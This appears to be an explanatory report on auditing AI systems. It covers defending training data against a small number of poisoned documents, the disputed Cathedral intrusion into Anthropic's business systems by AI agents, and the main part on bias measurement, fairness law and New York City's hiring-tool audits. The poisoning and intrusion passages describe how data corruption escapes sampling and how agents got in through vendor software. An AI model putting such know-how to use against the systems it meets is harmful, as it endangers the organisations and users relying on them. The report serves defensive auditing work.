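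Random sampling is a poor defence when only a few training documents are corrupted. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are corrupted. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Reading a million raises the chance to about 92%, but the auditor would still have to recognise the corrupted document. Seven volunteers needed about two years to check the labels on the 400,000 pages of the RVL-CDIP dataset, so people can't read training data on this scale.

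Provenance checks examine each document's source instead of its contents. An auditor can ask for a record of where each part of the data came from, when the company collected it and who has changed it since. The company can also store a fingerprint of every file at the time of collection. If a file no longer matches its fingerprint before training, someone has altered it or it has been damaged. Fingerprints are useful for collections like CommonPool that consist of links, because the owner of a web address can replace the picture there after the compilers have listed the address.

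Good records also help after a problem is discovered. If one document turns out to be malicious, the company can use them to find everything else from the same source, remove it and work out which models were trained on it.

Provenance checks can't show that a document was free of malicious content when the company copied it. If a web page was already malicious, its fingerprint will still match. Anyone can publish on the web, so knowing a page's source may reveal very little about its author's intentions. The checks are therefore more useful for fine-tuning data, which often come from a few known suppliers, than for a general web crawl. In either case, the company still needs filters, tests of the finished model and limits on what the model can do if it misbehaves.

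### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that a young security company, Cathedral, had entered some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral's AI agents got in through weaknesses in software Anthropic had bought from other vendors. Anthropic confirmed the entry, but the two companies disagreed about how serious it was and how Cathedral had behaved.

Cathedral had no individual contract for the test. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, explains that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's standing bug bounty programme. Such a programme lets outsiders test within published rules, without the company choosing the tester or the date.

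| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Its agents found ways in within 12 hours | The researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Access | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, some about advanced models | A limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records, but no users' conversations, source code or weights |
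| Conduct | It kept its access to data to the minimum | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
| Importance | Flaws in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

The two accounts are partly compatible. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase of the search, so both claims about time can be true. Cathedral could also have read sensitive messages about models without reaching the models themselves.

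Other points are harder for outsiders to settle. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it. The company shut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. The statement does not give the time between the first entry and the first alert. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) noted that Cathedral's report was still a draft, that the vendors and flaws remained unnamed, and that nobody had independently settled the dispute.

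The Post asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Connections between outside software and a company's own systems are a problem everywhere, but Stamos believed Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His judgement is the most useful outside one in the case, though it rests on a report by one of the parties.

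Both companies had an interest in how the public saw the incident. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and businesses and had raised $160 million. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been chief data officer at the Pentagon and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was less than a month away from its stock market debut. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own statements, and an agreed audit could have supplied some.

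Cathedral could see only its own side of the intrusion. An auditor working under a contract could have compared Cathedral's records with the logs of Anthropic and its vendors, which would show which files the agents opened, when the first alarm went off and who responded. The auditor could also have checked whether the affected products were in Anthropic's inventory and who had approved their connections.

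Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it says it deliberately kept its access to a minimum, so its test does not show how far a determined thief could have gone. A test agreed with Anthropic could continue past that point, with a decoy in place of the real weights and Anthropic's staff ready to stop it.

On the other hand, an agreed test might have missed this route. Companies often leave suppliers' software out of a penetration test, partly because they can't authorise an attack on another company's systems. Cathedral changed targets when its direct attempts failed, as a real attacker would. It also tested whether Anthropic's staff would notice an intruder without being told when to expect one. Auditors could get some of the same benefits by letting testers change targets and keeping the date from the security team.

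The two approaches also differ in how findings become public. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and the public would receive a version without sensitive details. With Cathedral, a newspaper had a draft while the parties still disagreed about basic facts. But the findings of an agreed audit can easily go unpublished if the contract lets the company control publication.

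Security researchers usually report a flaw privately first and allow time for a repair. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time it gives other organisations from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, in response to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others, so it did not apply to Cathedral. Cathedral told Anthropic and the vendors about its findings in October, and the story appeared later that month. Keeping the vendors' names and the flaws private reduced the risk that others would copy the attack, but customers of the same vendors could not tell whether they were exposed.

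Researchers who test without a contract also risk legal action if a company decides they broke its rules. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice. A tester who concealed part of an intrusion could lose that protection. Deciding whether a tester had done so would require the same logs that could settle the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic.

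## How do auditors measure bias?

Auditors measure bias by comparing how a system treats different groups of people. They can do this in several ways, and a tool that passes one test may fail another. In a hiring tool, bias can enter at five points:

- The company chooses what the tool should predict. If it chooses managers' ratings, the tool will learn the managers' prejudices along with their judgement.
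- The data may cover some groups badly. If few past applicants were women, the tool has little evidence about women.
- The model may rely on a stand-in for race or sex, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, even if nobody gives it that information directly.
- The employer chooses a cut-off score, which may exclude far more of one group than another.
- Recruiters decide what to do with the scores, and may overrule a low score more readily for some applicants than for others.

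Most measures of bias show only that outcomes differ, so an auditor who finds a gap still has to work out what caused it. One health-care algorithm was biased because it predicted cost instead of illness.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which the pymetrics auditors used, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection procedure substantially disadvantages the group.

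The rule has exceptions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

Suppose a tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and passes on 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, exactly on the line. That figure is certain for these 200 people, but the auditor usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general, and another 200 would probably give a different ratio. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio:

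standard error = √(0.5/50 + 0.6/40) ≈ 0.158

95% interval = ln(0.8) ± 1.96 × 0.158 ≈ −0.533 to 0.087

Here 0.5 and 0.6 are the shares of men and women the tool rejected, and 50 and 40 are the numbers it selected. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between about 0.59 and 1.09. The tool might select women at little more than half the men's rate, or it might slightly favour them, so this sample cannot show whether the tool is biased against women.

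With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and unchanged selection rates, the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor could be confident that the tool selects women less often than men, but would still not know whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

A tool that treats both groups equally can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If it selects half of all men and half of all women in the long run, a sample of 100 of each will show a ratio below 0.8 about one time in nine. If it selects only 10% of each, about 59% of such samples will fail, because a difference of two or three people is enough. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* also reports that the rule misses many cases of real discrimination and wrongly flags many fair practices.

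In very large samples, a test of statistical significance can flag even a small difference. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, yet the women's selection rate is 96% of the men's, an impact ratio of 0.96. American courts have used both significance tests and impact ratios, which can lead to opposite conclusions. Small samples can defeat a claim. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a man who argued that a promotion process had harmed men. The judge found his statistics insufficient, partly because they covered so few people.

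An auditor should therefore report the number of people in each group and the interval as well as the ratio.

### How a median can hide a difference

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of such tools, has auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. They compare these shares as if they were selection rates.

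Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Law 144* that this method examines only one possible cut-off. In one of their examples, two groups both average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The table uses standard deviations of 5 and 15 and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Cut-off | Selected from the group with similar scores | Selected from the group with spread-out scores | Lower impact ratio |
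|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 |

The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1. But an employer who interviewed only people with scores above 60 would exclude almost all of the first group, while one with a cut-off of 40 would put the second group at a disadvantage.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the auditing company Holistic AI, also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them ten models' scores for 77,460 candidates, along with the candidates' sex and ethnicity. The company's cut-off was 50 out of 100. In four of the 20 combinations of model and characteristic, the four-fifths rule gave different results at the median and at the real cut-off. In three of those four, the model passed at the median but failed at the real cut-off.

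Two proposed measures of bias take every possible cut-off into account: the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These are useful for a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs. If an employer has already chosen a cut-off, the auditor should test that one.

### Why fair measures conflict

The impact ratio doesn't take account of whether a tool's decisions are correct. If auditors know what happened to people afterwards, they can also compare its mistakes. For a tool that predicts reoffending, three measures are common:

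- Precision is the share of people flagged as dangerous who do reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

A tool's precision, miss rate and false positive rate usually can't all be equal across groups if the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends. For example, if half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, a tool with the same precision and miss rate for both groups will usually have a higher false positive rate for group A.

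| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. The general formula is

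false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

where b is the base rate. Once precision and the miss rate are equal, any difference in base rates must produce a difference in false-positive rates. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% with the same miss rate, the tool would have to flag 160 innocent people instead of 40, and its precision for that group would fall to 50%.

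In hiring, auditors can rarely make these comparisons, because employers don't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. This is one reason hiring audits rely so heavily on the impact ratio.

### A historical case: COMPAS

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that Northpointe made and sold to American courts and prisons. In 2016, ProPublica examined the tool using the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new criminal charges within two years. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

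| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Not charged again, but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Charged again, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision of a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who faced no new charges, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among people who did face new charges, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

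Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating had roughly the same chance of a new charge. The company argued that the error rates differed because the base rates did, and that ProPublica had mistaken this for bias.

Northpointe and ProPublica could both support their positions with the same records. Northpointe's standard suits a judge who has to interpret a score. ProPublica's focuses on people who would not have reoffended but may lose their freedom because of a mistake, and their interests seem at least as important as the judge's when the score can lead to detention. Neither measure is right for every decision, so an auditor has to choose one before seeing the results and explain the choice.

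Another problem is that the records show new charges, not new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between the groups. A tool that is equally precise across groups on these records may therefore not be equally precise at predicting actual crime.

Setting a different cut-off for each group can equalise false-positive rates, but then two people with the same score are treated differently because of their race. American law has prohibited different cut-offs by race or sex in employment since 1991.

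### Paired testing

If a tool selects fewer women than men, the women who applied may have been less qualified, or the tool may have treated equally qualified women worse. Paired testing can help distinguish these explanations. The auditor submits two versions of the same application that differ only in a detail that signals gender, such as the applicant's name. The qualifications are identical, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that detail.

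Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied this method to language models. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. For 801 applicants, they had a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use AI to choose teachers, so they built a simple screening tool. It prompted a language model to rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), given the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the answers.

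They first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results depended on which scores counted as selection. If only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. If a 4 also counted, white applicants did better, and if a 3 counted too, the groups were almost equal. The sample was too small for precise estimates, and the ratios could not show whether the applicants differed in ability.

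The paired test then went as follows:

1. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, pronouns and other clear signs of group, and left the rest alone.
2. They asked the models to guess each applicant's race and sex, to check that the changes worked. In most cases the guesses matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
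3. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate the applications, and compared the average ratings.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Mistral's models showed smaller differences by race. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, with résumés alone, with an explicit instruction to obey anti-discrimination rules, and with the jobs set in a mostly white district in West Virginia. The pattern was similar each time.

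These models are old, and other studies from the same period found differences in the opposite direction, so the results are poor evidence about any current hiring tool. They do show that an auditor should not assume which group a model will favour.

Paired testing can also miss bias. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before it rates an application, changing them will have no effect. The tool could still rate people lower for attending a women's college or living in a particular neighbourhood. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. A paired test that finds no difference shows only that the tool did not respond to the details the auditor changed, so auditors need the impact ratio as well.

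### A crowd audit of AI agents

Companies now sell AI agents that book appointments, shop and send messages for their users. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias in everyday decisions like these by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play characters who differed in race, gender identity or political ideology.

The model created 20 characters for each group, with their own names, backgrounds and personalities. Each character then chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. To cover ordinary life, the researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They measured bias as the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose an action. In one scenario, every character in four political groups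 completed the census online, but only 25% of those in the "very conservative" group did, a gap of 75 percentage points.

The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and kept 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations:

- Very conservative characters tended to prefer paper to digital options.
- Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. All of them made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, for example.
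- Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as a booking portal, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, even though the model had given them different personalities.

The count of 506 does not measure how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it and could replace a scenario up to three times if it produced no significant gap. At the usual 5% threshold, four independent attempts would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Cases turned up in about 63% of the combinations, so chance is unlikely to account for most of them. The researchers also ran 306 cases on two other models, and the groups came out in a similar order in 92.8% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max.

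It is less clear what the gaps mean for people who use agents. The characters within a group had different backgrounds and personalities, so this was not a paired test in which only one sign of group membership changed. The stereotype might have entered when the model invented the characters or when it chose their actions. A commercial agent would also usually have to infer a user's group, and would know much more about the user as an individual. If it did make such assumptions, small effects could add up. For example, someone whose agent always phones instead of using a form would have fewer written records to support a complaint or a refund.

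#### What the participants thought mattered

The researchers then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved a review. Participants saw two cases at a time and chose one, making 8,010 choices in total. They gave priority to high-stakes decisions, such as those about health, and to cases where every character in a group had acted alike. Some also said they favoured situations that affect many people. One participant preferred a case about meals to one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

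Larger gaps received higher priority in cases about political ideology, but not in cases about race or gender identity. The area of life, such as health or shopping, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. A scenario about socialising before a job interview ranked first, and one about reading to a child at bedtime ranked last.

On repeated pairs, two participants made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices were more informative, placing 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 expected from random choices.

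Some participants judged a case by whether the behaviour seemed realistic, and their own stereotypes affected this. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it "definitely fits". Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, although some had extreme gaps. Participants' rankings can suggest where auditors should look, but a low ranking is weak evidence that a case is harmless. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements and including people from the groups concerned.

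### What a disparity proves in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that it supports two kinds of claim. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another, and can be unlawful without proof of intent. Figures such as the impact ratio can serve as evidence for either claim, but aren't enough on their own to prove one.

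The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements excluded many more Black workers than white ones and had no significant relation to how well people did the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a case:

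1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A low impact ratio helps with the first step only if the worker can link it to a specific practice. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that relied on the racial make-up of different jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery, because those figures did not show what caused the difference. An audit of a hiring tool can supply that link if it separates the tool's effect from the effects of advertising, interviews and recruiters' decisions.

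The second step requires evidence about the job, such as whether people with higher scores perform better. For the third step, an auditor can test whether another model or cut-off would choose equally good workers with a smaller gap. A tool with a ratio above 0.8 may still be illegal, since an employer could have discriminated intentionally against a particular applicant.

### The federal position in late 2026

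The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, used to apply the doctrine of disparate impact to AI. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employers should assess the adverse impact of AI selection tools. Under the Trump administration, the agency has stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

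On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, was unconstitutional. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and explain how employers can justify a selection procedure. The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

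The opinion still accepts disparate impact as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and allows statistics as one piece of evidence. But it makes all three steps easier for employers. Plaintiffs would need strong proof that the practice caused the gap. Employers would need only a reasonable business purpose, and tests such as aptitude tests would be presumptively job-related. An alternative would have to be just as effective, taking cost into account.

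This reading faces serious objections. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court upheld the workers' claim although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the facts suggested a serious risk of intent, since Duke Power had segregated jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office takes its idea that disparate impact should serve to "smoke out" intent from an opinion that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone in the New Haven case. The majority in that case did not decide whether disparate impact was constitutional.

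Discriminatory intent is especially hard to prove with AI, because an employer may not know why a tool rejected someone. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact as a way to find out whether a tool measures what a job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to these tools.

Other federal bodies have followed the administration's policy. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has given up disparate-impact cases.

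The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that final action is scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Courts don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection procedures. The Supreme Court may soon say more about the role of statistics in a case it agreed to hear on 19 October, about admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland. According to Balingit's *Supreme Court to hear case on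 race in middle school admissions* (2026), the justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates. That is a different question from whether Title VII can impose liability without intent, but the answer could affect employment cases.

If judges adopt the stricter reading, an impact ratio alone will probably be less useful in court. A paired test in which changing the name changed the result would be stronger evidence, because it shows that the tool responded to a sign of race or sex. It would still not prove that the employer intended this or knew about it.

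## What have New York City's compulsory bias audits shown?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools every year and publish a summary of the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The audits have revealed little about whether hiring tools are biased, because few employers have published them and the figures are often incomplete, but they do show how a compulsory audit can go wrong.

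### What the law requires

The city enacted the law in late 2021 and left the details to the agency that enforces it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit if it does one of three things with the tool's output:

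- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's decision.

DCWP told auditors that the law covers an employer whose recruiters pick ten applicants and whose software then removes those who are not a "good fit". If the recruiters gave the software's output slightly less weight than their own scores, the employer would not need an audit.

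The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, there can be up to 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. The employer must then post the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

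Auditors cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. They don't need a licence, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may have its own product audited, but the employer must make sure that an audit took place. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no threshold that a tool has to meet. One made-up example in the rule is an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 64.2% of Hispanic applicants score above the median but only 37.5% of white applicants do, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33 compared with the highest-scoring combination of sex and race. An employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without breaking the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023),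 a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Null compliance

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice for candidates.

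They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Outsiders rarely know which software an employer uses, and they can't see how much weight recruiters give it. Two employers may use the same software, but only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance." An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or decided that it does not apply. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. It may also have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

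Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection for a later study, *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, as some reports covered several tools or jobs.

Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. The gap doesn't show how many break the city's audit law, since the law may not cover much of that software and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Compliance seemed to lapse after the first year. The researchers could find 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier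 results.

Some employers may have avoided the audits by giving up the tools. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the employment lawyer Michael Schulman says employers told him they had done this, and that some feared older methods would reach fewer diverse candidates. One lawyer's account can't show how common this was, but it means that an employer without an audit may have stopped using the tool because of the law rather than ignored the law.

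### What the published audits measured

Of the 44 reports, 75% used data about real applicants and 16% used test data, which can be artificial. In the other 9%, the researchers could not tell which kind was used. DCWP allows test data when there are too few real records, but sets no standard for the test data. In one audit, the scores of the imaginary applicants came from a random number generator. Such scores will usually look fair to every group, whatever the tool does, because the tool did not produce them.

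Audits with real data often pooled the records of several employers, which the rules allow even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records, but a reader usually can't tell how many it contributed. For example, an employer's tool might select 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. If the auditor pools these records with those of 9,900 men and 9,900 women from other employers, whose selection rates were 50% and 49%, the ratio becomes 0.97, and the employer can publish that figure.

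Pooling may also explain why reports from different employers sometimes contained the same numbers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Someone who collected all four could mistake one result for several independent ones.

For tools that score applicants, the audits compared groups only at the median, a weakness Filippi and colleagues had pointed out. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report differences across the whole range of scores. Most readers would have had difficulty checking how employers used the tools, because 62% of the audits did not make clear which jobs they covered. The audits also omitted the date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of cases, though the law requires that date to be disclosed.

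In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In the smaller collection that Wright and colleagues had studied, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit with some 20 ratios counts towards the 53% if just one is low. Many of the groups were also very small, and ratios for small groups often fall below 0.8 by chance.

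Neither figure is a good guide to hiring tools in general. Employers with poor results had the most reason to keep them private, so the published ratios may be better than the unpublished ones.

Some auditors also did not calculate the ratios as the rule requires. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In other reports, the selection rate in a table did not match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it.

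The law sets no pass mark, so some auditors and vendors made up their own. One dashboard showed every result in green, although the audit had used only test data. Another auditor said that tools had "passed" various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### How missing data can change the result

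Applicants don't always state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for a large majority of them. Under the rules, auditors must report how many people have missing data but exclude them from the ratios. DCWP also prohibits auditors from filling the gap with inferred demographic data.

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women and 10 of 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. The published impact ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The true ratio depends on the sex of those 50 applicants.

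| If the 50 unknown applicants were | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 25 men and 25 women, with 5 of each advancing | 55 of 125 | 45 of 125 | 0.82 |
| 10 men who advanced and 40 women who did not | 60 of 110 | 40 of 140 | 0.52 |

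Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. The rules don't require auditors to report how many of the unknown applicants advanced, so the calculation has to allow for anything from none of them to all of them. For each group in turn, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to it:

lowest selection rate = s / (a + x)

highest selection rate = (s + x) / (a + x)

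Here a is the number of known applicants in the group, s is the number of them who advanced, and x is the number of applicants with missing data. The researchers then divided both rates by the published rate of the most selected group. In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40 of 150 to 90 of 150, so the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.20. If the audit also reported that 10 of the 50 applicants with missing data had advanced, the same assumption would give a single impact ratio, 0.67. The researchers therefore want auditors to publish selection rates for people with missing data too.

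The lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This share includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and it assumes that the people with missing data all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They also doubted this assumption, because people who withhold such information may differ from those who give it. Neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased, but the difference between them shows how much an audit's result can depend on the people the auditors left out.

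The problem was worst for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans. Many audits had so few applicants known to belong to these groups that even a little missing data could have moved the groups' ratios to almost any value.

### How the city enforced the law

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

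Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and so has a commercial interest in strict enforcement, but their figures agree with DLA Piper's. The violations remain potential because nobody has fully investigated them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none, where a breach is hardest to detect.

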